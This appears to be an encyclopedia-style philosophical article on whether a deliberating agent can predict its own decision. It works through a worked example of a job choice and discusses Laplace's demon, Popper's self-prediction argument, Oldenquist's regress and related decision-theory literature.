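# Predicting one's own decision: why a deliberating agent cannot wait for the prediction to settle what it will do

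## Deciding, predicting and the temptation to wait

Self-prediction, in philosophy and decision theory, means forming a belief, from evidence or causes, about what one will decide or do. Much of it is routine, as when people foresee that they will forget a password or lose their nerve, and plan around it. The hard case is predicting a decision one is still making. Since about 1950, philosophers have argued over whether anyone can do this and what the answer means for free will. Decision theorists similarly dispute whether a person can assign a probability to an act while still choosing whether to do it.

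It is nine o'clock, and Ann must accept one of two job offers, L or R, by noon. She has been weighing salary against colleagues and a long commute against a short one, but she is no closer to a decision. She also believes that her character, her brain and her circumstances fully determine which job she will choose. So she plans to stop weighing reasons, work out from those causes which job she is going to choose, and go along with the result. She thinks that if her choice is already determined, calculating it should work as well as agonising over it.

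### Deliberation and prediction

Ann proposes to give up deliberation, the process of weighing options that ends in a decision. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes it as practical reasoning aimed at choosing a course of action, which is something a person does. Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, likewise treat it as an active process, so it is odd to think of merely watching it happen.

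An option is an act that the agent believes it can choose or not choose. Part of this is a belief about what choosing would achieve. Ann, for example, presumes that she would take job L if and only if she chose to. Kapitan's example of Nadia shows that this belief is not enough. Nadia walks into an ice cream shop, sure that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, it would give her a rash, and she has come to believe that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She therefore no longer deliberates about chocolate, although it is still true that she would eat it if she chose it.

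So a deliberator must also regard the choice as open in some further sense, and philosophers disagree about what that sense is. Richard Taylor, one of Kapitan's targets, held that she must take her choice to be undetermined. If he was right, Ann contradicts her own beliefs every time she deliberates. Kapitan replies that some people deliberate while believing that causes fix every phase of their deliberation. He also imagines a hiker at a fork in the path, whose companion asks whether he knows of anything that will cause him to take one branch or the other. The hiker answers that he is not aware of any such thing and that, as far as he can tell, it is up to him. He is saying only that he knows of no such cause, and there may still be one. Kapitan therefore bases openness on what the deliberator believes. Job L is open to Ann as long as neither taking it nor turning it down follows from what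 she now believes. A convinced determinist can meet that condition, provided she does not yet know which choice the causes will produce. If Ann's calculation ever succeeded, on this account, one of the two jobs would no longer be open to her.

A decision is the outcome of deliberation. Oldenquist (1967), in the encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction*, defines it as settling for oneself what to try to do, or what to put up with. The word "try" matters because deciding guarantees very little about the future. Ann may decide on L at five to twelve and then find that the firm has withdrawn the offer, or she may change her mind.

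A person can come to expect the same outcome by predicting it or by deciding on it, but she answers a different question in each case. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives the example of a player who expects to lose a sports match. If she is predicting, she asks whether she will lose, which anyone could ask about anyone, and answers with evidence such as her opponent's serve. A player who is deciding asks whether *to* lose, which nobody else can settle for her, and answers with whatever she takes to count in favour of losing, such as a bribe.

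Hieronymi also imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you, credibly, that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will walk, but the prediction doesn't make you walk. If you are to walk intentionally, the scientists still have to bring you to decide to walk, and you will decide on the basis of considerations in favour of walking. Ann's plan has the same gap. Suppose that at half past eleven her calculation comes out as L. She has not accepted anything yet. She still has to decide whether to go along with the result, and the calculation has given her no reason to prefer L, only (at best) evidence that she will take it.

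People are often tempted to let a prediction replace a decision, even when no brain science is involved. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money and announces that he will probably gamble it away at the track. You tell him that savings or home repairs would be better. He agrees, but says you have missed his point, since he is only predicting. White wants to distinguish coping responsibly with a failing one foresees from merely acquiescing in it, and he argues that this requires limits on using self-prediction as a ground for choice. Ann's case is a purer example of the temptation. The gambler knows what would be best and predicts that he will not do it, whereas Ann has no view yet about which job is better and hopes that a forecast will spare her from forming one.

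### Determinism and sufficient causes

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write it as a function:

U_t = f_L(U_0)

Here U_0 is the state of the whole universe at a chosen moment, U_t is its state at any later moment, and f_L is a law-like function that assigns exactly one later state to each initial state. The function must be law-like because some function or other connects the successive states of any universe, even one full of chance.

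Ann thinks that her character, her brain and her circumstances are causally sufficient for her choice, meaning that, given those causes and the laws, that choice and no other must follow. Determinism does not imply this. Carl Hoefer explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, using the example of Ted, who normally goes to the fridge for a beer when a televised football game starts. The start of the game is sufficient only if nothing interferes, and the list of possible interferences, from a phone call with tragic news to an approaching asteroid, is endless. Ann's causes likewise suffice for L only if nothing interferes, such as her mother calling at eleven to argue for R. For this reason philosophers of science mostly define determinism by the state of the whole world, which leaves nothing outside to interfere. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive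 Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, adds that even a complete list of past events would not entail the future unless one also stipulated that the list was complete.

Ann can fairly repair her belief by widening "circumstances" to cover everything that bears on her choice before noon. But her circumstances then include what goes on in her head between nine and noon, and the calculation is part of that.

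### Laplace's demon

The idea behind Ann's plan goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In a book of 1814, translated into English in 1902 as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all these data. To this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future just as it sees the past. Laplace made no exception for human choices. A few lines earlier, he insisted that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it.

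Laplace took astronomy as his model of successful prediction. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet that Edmond Halley expected back, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet came back that spring, within about a month of the date. Unlike Ann's prediction of her own decision, Clairaut's calculation could not affect what it predicted.

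The demon also observes the universe from outside. Rummens and Cuypers call a universe externally predictable if an observer outside it could predict all its future states from its initial state and its laws. They hold that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability, which would require a subsystem within the universe, such as a person or a computer, to predict everything that will happen there. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, commenting on Ismael, call it a common error to suppose that an agent in the world could work out the rest just by gathering the facts about how things are now and applying the laws.

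Ismael identifies two unavoidable handicaps for a predictor inside the world. It can use only knowledge available inside the world, and its predicting is itself an event there, so it may disturb what it predicts. The first handicap is more severe than it sounds. Because no physical influence travels faster than light, a description of the world at nine o'clock has to cover everything within three light-hours of Ann, a distance greater than the radius of Uranus's orbit, to determine what she does at noon. At nine, information about what is then happening in the outer parts of that region has not reached Ann or anyone near her, and it will keep arriving until noon.

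The example rules out strict entailment, though hardly anyone would expect events near Uranus to decide which job a person takes. Anyone who predicts from within has less information than determinism requires, so some unlisted fact could upset even an excellent prediction. Good forecasts of people are still possible, because someone who cannot predict everything may still be able to predict a particular decision. To find what is special about Ann's position, we have to look at the disturbance.

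### Three questions about one choice

In her plan, Ann treats three different questions as one. Do the past and the laws of nature fix her choice? Could anyone predict it? Could Ann herself predict it from its causes while she is still choosing?

Hoefer concludes that, for humans and other finite agents in the world, whether an event is fixed in advance has no logical connection to whether they can predict it. A deterministic system may be so sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state that no finite observer could predict its behavior. Conversely, in a world with some chance in it, a friend who has known Ann for twenty years might predict her choices correctly nearly every time. Takacs, however, would define determinism as predictability in principle. The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict itself, also defined it this way in a later book.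 Under that definition, asking whether Ann's choice is fixed is the same as asking whether it could in principle be predicted. This does not help Ann, because even if someone could in principle predict her choice, she may not be able to.

Ann's position differs from that of other people, including her friend of twenty years, whom we can call Ben. Suppose that at nine o'clock Ben has a flawless science of human choice, a perfect record of Ann's brain and of everything that will reach her before noon, and unlimited computing power. Suppose also that he cannot contact her. Oldenquist suggests shutting such a predictor in a dungeon or sending him to a distant planet, so that he cannot spoil his prediction by telling the person about it. Ben can then work out that Ann will choose, say, R. Because his calculation has no effect on her, he can leave it out of the causes he has to consider.

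If Ann has the same science, record and computing power, her calculation can affect her choice in a way that Ben's cannot. It takes up the morning she would have spent thinking about colleagues and commutes, and its result might reassure or annoy her. These are events in her brain before noon that bear on what she does at noon, so a complete list of the causes of her choice has to include the calculation and its result, which she does not have until she has finished. Bok (2007), in *The Implications of Advances in Neuroscience for Freedom of the Will*, makes the same point about scientists who plan to tell a woman what they have predicted she will choose. To allow for the effect of telling her, they would need to know the result of their calculation in order to reach it.

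Bok allows an exception when the prediction makes no difference to what the woman does. The scientists can then leave the prediction out of their calculation and still be right. They can tell a woman who has fallen off a cliff exactly where she will land, and they can tell a woman who has resolved to ignore them, and succeeds, what she will do. Ann cannot use this exception, because she plans to do whatever the calculation indicates.

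None of this makes Ann's choice any less caused. If determinism is true, the past and the laws fix how her calculation goes, where she gets stuck and which letter she signs, and Ben can follow all of it from his dungeon. Ann, at her desk, still cannot infer her choice from its causes.

### The waiting argument

Ann accepts that her choice will come about through what happens in her, and she intends to work hard at finding out what that will be. Her plan differs from the cruder mistake of thinking that effort is pointless because the future is already fixed, and so no longer trying. Bok compares that mistake to declining to make coffee because it is already determined whether there will be coffee in the pot tomorrow. If there is going to be coffee, that is because somebody will grind the beans and switch on the machine.

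Her trouble is closer to one that Ismael describes in an endnote. Ismael remarks that "wait and see" does not work for one's own upcoming decisions, because waiting will not generally produce a decision, and without a decision there is nothing to see. The waiting argument applies this point to someone who tries to calculate her choice while she waits. What Ann will choose depends on how her deliberation goes, and her attempt to predict the choice from its causes is now part of that deliberation. She therefore cannot wait for the prediction to settle her choice, because she cannot complete it until she has finished the deliberation it was meant to replace.

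## Popper's argument that no predictor can fully predict itself

Karl Popper argued that a machine inside the world cannot predict all its own future states, even if deterministic laws govern everything. The machine's difficulty resembles Ann's, because it has to calculate a future that depends partly on its own calculating. Popper made the argument in a two-part article of 1950, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and developed it in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s but published only in 1982. Many physicists believed that Newton's theory implied determinism and that only quantum theory had overturned it. Popper wanted to show that prediction from inside the world has limits under Newton's theory too.

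### The machine and its task

Laplace's demon has infinitely precise information about every particle, so nobody could test a claim about what it would foresee. Baczyński (1999) recounts in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* that Popper therefore moved the demon into the physical world and made it a machine, which he called a predictor. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács quotes Popper's specification from *The Open Universe*. The predictor has all the universal laws of physics at its disposal and can perform any relevant calculation. It is also a physical thing and part of the system it predicts, which makes it an embedded predictor.

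Popper kept the prediction tasks modest. Each task specifies an event in a bounded and sufficiently isolated mechanical system, such as the speed of a particle at a certain moment, and how precise the prediction has to be. In the 1950 article, "scientific" determinism is the thesis that for every such task one can construct a predictor that carries it out. In *The Open Universe*, it becomes the thesis that one can predict, from within any closed physical system, the system's state at any future moment to any chosen precision.

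The later version also includes what Popper called the principle of accountability. John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, puts the principle as a question: given how accurately I want to know the future, how accurately must I know the present? An astronomer who wants to predict the date of a comet's return to within a day must be able to work out beforehand how precisely to measure its position now. Otherwise she could blame every failed prediction on measurements that were too rough. The physicist Mendel Sachs objected that human limitations make the principle impossible to satisfy. Baczyński thinks the definition survives, because Popper's purpose was to rule out such excuses and so make determinism refutable.

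### Why the machine cannot get ahead of itself

The thesis covers every task, including tasks about predictors. Takács gives the example of two machines, one that can only do arithmetic and one that can only play chess, neither of which can predict the other. To predict both, a machine must contain a full description of each, and to predict everything, it must contain a full description of itself.

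Suppose that at nine o'clock an engineer gives a predictor the laws of nature and a description of its own present state, and asks it to predict its complete state at noon. Each step of the calculation changes the machine's memory, and if it finishes by noon, its memory at noon will contain the answer. A complete description of the machine at noon must therefore include the answer, which the machine does not have until it finishes.

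If the machine simulates itself step by step, and simulating each step takes at least one step, the simulation can never get ahead of the machine. It doesn't reach the machine's noon state until noon or later, when the result is no longer a prediction.

A machine can sometimes predict its own future state by a short cut. For example, a machine built to wipe its memory every day at 11:55 a.m. and then stand idle could correctly report at 10 a.m. that its memory would be blank at noon. This is consistent with Popper's conclusion, because he denied only that a predictor can predict *all* its future states. The machine still has no short cut for predicting the steps it goes through to produce its report.

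Popper illustrated the problem with a man who draws a plan of the room he is in. The plan is never complete, because it never shows the movement his hand is making at that moment. The difficulty is mostly one of timing, since to draw his hand where it will be when he finishes, the man has to know in advance how the drawing will go. The plan must also include a picture of itself, with a smaller picture inside that, but at any fixed level of detail these pictures eventually become too small to matter.

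Popper extended his argument from self-prediction to the rest of the world. A predictor that cannot foresee its own states also cannot foresee how it will affect its surroundings, so it will fail to predict some events there when its effects are strong. He concluded that "scientific" determinism is false.

Agassi (2022) argues in *Versions of Determinism* that using a second machine to predict the first does not escape Popper's argument, because two predictors together are also a predictor, and so is a whole community of them. If Ben predicts Ann and Carla predicts Ben, nobody has yet predicted Carla. If Ann predicts Carla, each of the three has to wait for another's result. Any single event can still be predicted if somebody outside the circle is free to predict it, which is why Ben can succeed from his dungeon.

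### The comparison with Gödel

Rummens and Cuypers count three arguments in Popper's 1950 article. By their account, two of them come down to the claims that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself. The third uses a result that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules that can be applied mechanically, can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

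Popper turned this into a question about a physical event. Suppose that at noon someone will ask a computer whether the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that the computer cannot predict at nine whether it will be able to answer, because the question of consistency is undecidable for it, and so the question about its future performance is too.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not take up mathematical questions. An engineer can build one that responds to them with an error message. The message is a physical event that the machine can predict at nine, so Popper has not found an event that every predictor must miss. This seems right, because a machine can predict what it will print when someone poses a problem even if it cannot solve the problem.

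The step-by-step argument above needs no theorem of logic, although Takács holds that Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and that Popper's case depends on applying it correctly. Both results concern a system that is rich enough to represent itself but cannot settle something about itself. Popper's result depends on timing, because his predictor fails if its answer comes too late, whereas Gödel's theorem is about what follows from a set of axioms, however long anyone takes to derive it.

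Rummens and Cuypers cite a passage near the end of Popper's 1950 article where he seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing, and they agree. They object that the arguments about self-description depend on the predictor's limited capacity. If it could store unlimited information and finish any calculation in time, its description of itself need not lag behind. They look for an event that even such a predictor would fail to predict, and their example is the behavior of a device that does the opposite of any prediction revealed to it.

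Their objection matters for the question of what determinism implies. It matters less for Ann because she has a finite brain and only three hours, so limits that come from finite memory and speed still apply to her.

### Partial and approximate self-prediction

Popper's argument leaves a gap in Ann's case, because she wants to predict only one letter, not her complete state at noon. The argument does not rule out a great deal of partial self-prediction. Ann can predict that she will be at her desk at noon and hungry by one without simulating any of her neurons.

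According to Baczyński, Popper ruled out only the ability to predict from within at *every* chosen degree of precision. A predictor can still succeed at any level of precision coarse enough to ignore its own effects on what it predicts. Clairaut could ignore his effect on Halley's comet altogether, but whether Ann can ignore her effect on her own decision depends on how close that decision is. If she already leans heavily towards L, an hour of calculating will probably not change that, and a rough forecast will do. But if the two jobs are almost level in her mind, a little irritation with the calculation could tip her towards the job with the shorter commute, so the answer to even a coarse question like "L or R" depends on fine detail.

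So the argument rules out only one way for a person to predict a choice she is still making, which is to predict everything about herself first.

### What we shall know only tomorrow

Popper also had an argument against predicting the future that does not involve a machine simulating itself. He used it against historicism, his name for theories that claim to foresee the course of history. According to an article in Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

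The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Popper found convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could spell out tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. The blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this in *Can we predict the future course of history?* by asking us to imagine someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. Popper used "growth of knowledge" to mean the acceptance of theories that scientists now reject or have never heard of, rather than the mere appearance of new ideas.

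Agassi, who studied with Popper, gives the example of Karl Marx, who noted that steam engines become more efficient as they get bigger and inferred that big capital would drive the middle classes out of business. Soon after Marx's death, people found new uses for electric dynamos and motors, and small firms could buy power from the mains. Marx's forecast failed because it depended on an invention's future uses, which he could not foresee.

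The same thing can happen to a single decision. Suppose the firm offering job R has promised Ann a letter at eleven, stating the salary. At nine she does not know the figure, so if her choice depends on it, she cannot yet say which job she will take. Popper concluded more generally that scientists who cannot predict what they will know tomorrow do not know how they will act tomorrow either. That is too strong, because the argument applies only to decisions that depend on what the agent will learn. If Ann would take L whatever the letter said, she can foresee her choice without foreseeing the letter. Even if the salary matters, she can predict that she will take R if it is above a certain sum.

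Ben may also have seen the letter. He can then know its contents even though Ann does not, whereas nobody can know a theory that no one has yet thought of. Baczyński reports a related criticism by the philosopher Anthony O'Hear, who held that Popper's difficulties all come from trying to know about one's own knowledge and do not extend to predicting what people will learn about the rest of the world.

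### Which determinism does it refute?

Popper defined determinism in terms of prediction, and his critics asked whether this made it too easy to refute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie pointed out that a determinist need not care whether anyone can finish the calculation before the event happens. The event was determined if a sufficiently full description of the earlier state entailed it, and we may be able to see that it did once the event has happened.

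Popper accepted this. In *The Open Universe* he replied that he had argued only against "scientific" determinism, and that his argument does not apply to irrefutable versions such as Gallie's. He still claimed to have refuted the belief that we can improve our predictions as much as we like, and with it the claim that the success of science supports determinism. Maynard Smith reads him the same way, and adds that for Popper one can hold that every event has a cause and still reject Laplace's argument.

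Agassi thinks that even this claims too much. By Popper's own standard, a scientific theory must be consistent and must conflict with some possible observation. But if Popper's argument works, the theory of a deterministic world containing a perfect predictor is inconsistent, so it was never scientific. Popper has shown that one way of making determinism testable is impossible, but others may exist. A physicist could take Newton's framework, add a list of forces and claim that it includes every force in nature. That theory would be deterministic, and an experiment could refute it without anyone assuming that the world contains a machine able to predict itself.

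Takács, by contrast, reports that for Popper the impossibility of self-prediction suggests that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Popper did believe that the future is open. Frederick (2010) explains in *Popper and Free Will* that Popper thought free will requires physical indeterminism, though he also thought indeterminism is not enough, since a merely undetermined choice would be a matter of chance. But he had other arguments for an open future, including ones from special relativity and the nature of scientific theories. Given his answer to Gallie, the argument about self-prediction cannot show by itself that the future is open, so Ann may still believe that the past and the laws of nature fix her choice.

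### Takács's stronger version

Takács argues that self-prediction is impossible even for a predictor with every advantage that Rummens and Cuypers allow. In their example, one system predicts another. Takács criticizes them for neglecting self-prediction, which is supposed to be the more basic case. Drawing on Popper, Takács argues that as soon as a prediction affects the person it is about, the predictor and that person form a single system, so the prediction becomes a self-prediction.

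The argument adapts a thought experiment by Donald MacKay, who wrote about brains and free will in the 1960s. Peter's brain works as mechanically as a clock. A computer has the laws of nature and a set of facts S about his brain and surroundings, and from these it deduces his decision, D. Peter reads D on a monitor before he has acted. Learning anything changes his brain, so the relevant facts are no longer S but S′, which is S together with his awareness of D:

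laws and S, therefore D

laws and S′, therefore D′

The correct prediction is now D′. But if Peter reads D′, his brain changes again, and so on without end. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty.

The move from D to D′ contains a mistake, because adding a premise to a valid deduction never cancels its conclusion. If the laws and S entail D, they still entail it when we add the fact that Peter has read the monitor. So if reading the monitor would make him decide differently, S must have left out his reading it. D was then a prediction about a Peter who does not look at the screen, rather than a correct prediction that later went out of date.

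Takács also treats the possibility that a self-prediction fails as proof that it must. Reading a prediction changes Peter's brain, but it need not change his decision. He might read that he will vote for the Democrats and then vote for them. Takács says that Peter can always contradict the prediction, but not everyone would. The argument shows only that a self-prediction can fail if it ignores its own effect.

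Takács seeks firmer support in Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Victor Gijsbers has argued that the same reasoning limits predictors. He concludes that a predictor will not *in general* succeed, whereas Takács writes in summary that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. This second claim contradicts Takács's earlier concession that a predictor may be right about an independent agent.

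One part of the restatement does apply to Ann. Unlike Ben, she cannot keep the result from herself, so her calculation always has to allow for her learning it. In her case, though, learning the result would not make it wrong, because she plans to obey the monitor and will take L if it shows L and R if it shows R. Her problem is getting the monitor to show either letter.

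## Why a deliberator that analyses its own deliberation must wait for itself

The monitor stays blank because Ann will not choose a job until her calculation names one, and the calculation cannot name one until it has worked out how her choosing will end. The waiting argument has six steps:

1. Which job Ann decides on depends on how her deliberation goes.
2. Her causal analysis, including its result, is part of that deliberation.
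3. A complete analysis of the causes of her decision must therefore cover itself, right up to its own result.
4. So the analysis cannot be complete before the deliberation has ended.
5. Under her plan, the deliberation cannot end before the analysis is complete.
6. So neither ends, unless something outside the plan ends them.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The idea that a predictor inside the world cannot predict its own future states before they occur comes from Popper. Oldenquist applied a similar idea to decisions, and Ismael remarked that someone who waits to see what she will decide may find no decision to observe.

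A determinist has no reason to reject the first step, though a fatalist would. Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, holds that from an observer's point of view, practical deliberation is ideally what causes the action. He adds that people don't deliberate all the time, so it is safer to say that their beliefs and desires cause what they do.

Ann plans to obey the result of her calculation, so the calculation is a cause of her decision. This answers a possible objection to the second step, that the calculation merely goes on alongside her deliberation. *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024) reports that Ismael uses the term "negative interference" for the way a predictor's own activity unsettles what it predicts, and Ann's case is an extreme example.

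The fourth step assumes that the analysis follows causes in the order they occur. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes where such an analysis gets stuck. He imagines an isolated room containing a row of dominoes, a heavy block and a computer with a mechanical arm. The computer simulates everything in the room, including itself, to find out whether the last domino will fall. At a set moment before that domino's turn, the arm must put the block in one of two slots to indicate the prediction. When the simulation reaches the arm's movement, it needs the computer's prediction to continue, but there is no prediction yet because the simulation has not reached the last domino's turn.

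Syrakos arranges the slots so that the block always makes the prediction false. But the simulation gets stuck before that matters, and it would get stuck in the same place if the block always made the prediction true. Ann is in this second situation because she will make any prediction true by obeying it.

### Oldenquist's regress

Ann might try to list all the other causes first and then check separately whether her prediction would change them. Oldenquist works through this strategy in *Self-Prediction*. He assumes that decisions are events and so can have causes, which many philosophers would deny. He also gives the predictor, S, unlimited knowledge of past circumstances and causal laws. He then asks whether S can have causal knowledge of S's own coming decision, which means deriving the decision from what S knows to be all the relevant causes. A forecast that is only likely to be right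 does not count.

Suppose that circumstances C are sufficient for decision D, and that S predicts this. Call the prediction P. S does not yet *know* that C is sufficient, because there might be some further circumstance that leads to the opposite decision. P itself is an obvious candidate. Oldenquist mentions a man who predicts that he will take the easy way out, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. So S has to establish that the following is false:

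(1) C and P together are sufficient for not-D.

With unlimited knowledge of causes and laws, S can do that. But S's knowledge that (1) is false is a new fact about S, which Oldenquist calls P1, and it too might influence the decision. S now has to establish that this is false:

(2) C and P1 together are sufficient for not-D.

S's knowledge that (2) is false, along with whatever S feels about it, is another possible influence, P2. Each check adds one more item to check, so S's calculation never covers all the possible causes.

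If C is sufficient for D, as Oldenquist supposes, nothing else that happens can produce not-D, and S's prediction is true. The regress shows that S cannot certify the list of causes as complete, not that the prediction could always turn out wrong. S may still have excellent evidence for D and so make a good forecast of the decision. The regress rules out only a forecast that S has derived from a list known to be complete.

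Even that conclusion may be too strong. Suppose S knows a general law that no thought S has about S's own predictions will change this decision. The law covers P1, P2 and all the rest at once, and it also covers S's knowledge of the law, which is itself such a thought. Astronomers rely on something similar. Oldenquist points out that an astronomer's final prediction of a supernova is also missing from the data it is based on. The omission is harmless because the laws of nature prevent thoughts from setting off a supernova, even though it is logically possible. A person who had firmly settled on L might likewise know that her thoughts about her decision would not change it. Ann cannot know this about herself, because she has arranged for her decision to depend on her prediction.

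### Sixty seconds of thought

An endless series of checks sounds like a task that would take forever, but it need not if each check takes a fraction of the time of the one before. Suppose that Ann thinks about the two jobs in the ordinary way for 60 seconds. She then simulates her whole deliberation, including the simulating, ten times faster than it happens. If the deliberation takes T seconds in all, the simulation takes T/10, so:

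T = 60 + T/10

This gives 0.9T = 60, so T is about 66.7 seconds.

No real person or machine could do this because, as with Popper's predictor, a step-by-step simulation of oneself never gets ahead of oneself. Syrakos imagines a computer that predicts itself at twice the speed of events, and derives an absurdity. After 30 seconds, the computer has worked out what its memory will contain at 60 seconds. That memory will include a prediction of its state at 120 seconds, that state will include a prediction for 240 seconds, and so on. Unless the computer is idle, it would have to fit its entire future into a finite memory. We can still grant Ann the impossible speed to see whether a shortage of time was her only problem.

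The simulated Ann also thinks for 60 seconds and then simulates herself, but at ten times the speed, so her thinking takes 6 seconds of real time. The Ann that she simulates thinks for 0.6 seconds, and the next for 0.06. In seconds from the start, the schedule looks like this:

| | Starts ordinary thinking | Starts simulating | Due to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 60 | 66⅔ |
| First simulated Ann | 60 | 66 | 66⅔ |
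| Second simulated Ann | 66 | 66.6 | 66⅔ |
| Third simulated Ann | 66.6 | 66.66 | 66⅔ |

The times add up to 60 + 6 + 0.6 + 0.06 + … = 66⅔ seconds, so infinitely many simulations fit into a little over a minute.

None of them returns an answer. Ann is going to take whichever job the first simulated Ann takes, who is going to take whichever job the second one takes, and so on. At every moment before 66⅔ seconds, the most deeply nested Ann is still doing her ordinary thinking. At 66⅔ seconds all of them are due to finish together, but each needs a letter from the next one down, and there is no last one to supply it. If d₀ is Ann's decision, d₁ the first simulated Ann's decision and so on, all that her plan guarantees is:

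d₀ = d₁ = d₂ = …

Both L at every level and R at every level satisfy this. The equation for the time has exactly one solution, but the equation for the decision amounts to d = d, which is true whatever she decides.

So Ann lacks a starting point as well as time. Syrakos raises the same problem for any program whose only task is to compute what it will itself do. The programmer has nothing to start from, because what the program will do depends on instructions she has not yet written. A weather forecaster can start from the present state of the atmosphere, which does not depend on the forecasting program.

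Ann's 60 seconds of ordinary thinking do not give the simulation a useful starting point. Suppose she ends them preferring L. If that preference settles her decision, she can accept L then, and the simulation adds nothing. Spohn makes this point in the talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*. Once a person has judged one act best, he says, it is easy to predict that she will take it (if she is rational), but the prediction follows from the decision and contributes nothing to it. But if Ann sets her preference aside and obeys the simulation, every simulated Ann does the same, and the preference has no effect at any level.

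She might try a compromise, letting both her reasons and the prediction count. A small model shows what happens. Let x be the strength of her final inclination towards L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the strength it would have on her reasons alone, and let w be the weight that she gives to the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, it is also x, so:

x = (1 − w)a + wx

For any w below 1, the solution is x = a. Even if Ann gives the prediction 90% of the weight, she ends up with the same inclination her reasons alone would have given her. But if w is 1, as Ann plans, the equation becomes x = x and any inclination satisfies it.

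### Ways of getting an answer anyway

Ann could stop the series at, say, the third simulated Ann, but the real Ann would then have to supply that simulation's letter herself. If she types L, it passes up through every level and appears on her monitor as a prediction that she will take L, so she has chosen by guessing.

A better idea is for Ann to fix a default in advance, such as taking the better-paid job if she has no result by half past eleven. Then a simulation that she cuts off at any level has an answer to pass to the level above, and it will correctly predict that she takes the better-paid job. But to pick that default over "take the job nearer home", she has to compare salaries and commutes, which is the work she hoped to avoid. She can't escape the choice by declining to pick a default either. Spohn argues that refusing to answer "What shall I do?" is itself a decision to let things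 go. Ann has to reply by noon, so if she lets things go, she loses both jobs.

Ann might use a rough rule about her character to predict her choice. She is cautious, and cautious people take the job nearer home, so she concludes that she will take R. She can reason this way without simulating herself or claiming to list every cause, so Oldenquist's regress is no objection to it. Her prediction may well be reliable, but she still has to decide whether to take R.

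*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the decision theorist James M. Joyce, who holds that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". The post replies that "always" is too strong. Someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to avoid whatever he expects to do, and it doesn't seem fallacious for him to take that into account. Similarly, someone who takes pride in acting in character has some reason to do what her character would lead one to expect. In both cases, though, the reason comes from what the person enjoys or values, not from the likelihood alone, and it has to be weighed against the person's other reasons.

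Ann can also learn what suits her from a rule about her character. If ten years of long commutes have made her miserable, that is evidence that she will take R and a consideration in favour of taking it. When she uses it as a consideration, she is deliberating again. Hieronymi grants that prediction can turn into decision in this way. My best friend predicts what I will do because she knows how I will reason about the facts at hand. If I try to predict it on the same grounds, I go over the facts that I will find sufficient to decide, so it seems I would end up deciding.

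Trusting the rule's record is also a problem. Ann's evidence that she chooses cautiously comes from occasions when she weighed her options. If she now follows the rule without weighing them, its prediction will come true again, even if weighing them would have led her to choose more boldly this time.

**Accepting any prediction that would confirm itself.** If Ann will do whatever she predicts, she could stop looking for the right prediction and adopt any that adopting it would make true. Beliefs sometimes help to make themselves true. The forum discussion *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives self-confidence as an example. People who think they can improve are more likely to try, and so to become competent, while those who think they cannot may never try.

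Too many predictions pass Ann's test. "I will take L" and "I will take R" both pass. "I will turn down both jobs" also passes if she is willing to obey it, no matter how badly that would suit her.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares choices of this sort with a puzzle about truth. The Liar, "What I am saying now is false", leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. We can call the Truth Teller, "The sentence I am uttering now is true", either true or false without contradiction, but Gaifman thinks it is just as faulty. To find out whether it is true, we have to find out whether what it asserts is so, but it asserts only that it is true, so we never reach anything that could settle the question.

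He then gives a parallel case about choice. Adam can take one or both of two boxes, each containing $10. Mr Z., whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. His expectation is correct, but it cannot give him any extra reason to take the second box. Suppose he could open that box only by paying someone $11. Paying $11 to get $10 is irrational, so Adam would forfeit the bonus if he paid in the hope of earning it. Adam has to choose as he would if Mr Z. had promised nothing.

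Ann's prediction that she will take L is similar. It is correct if she acts on it, but it doesn't help her choose between L and R. To pick one of the self-confirming predictions, she has to ask which she would like to make true, which means asking which job to take.

A deliberator might still learn from somebody else what she will decide. Hieronymi imagines a person whose best friend is sure that she will adopt a child. The person trusts her friend and so believes this too, but she does not yet see the reasons as the friend expects her to, and she has not decided. Hieronymi thinks the person can stay confident while she works towards the decision. If that is right, being certain of a choice need not prevent someone from making it. The waiting argument allows for this, because the friend's prediction need not be a product of the deliberation it is about. But the person who believes the prediction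 still has to make the decision.

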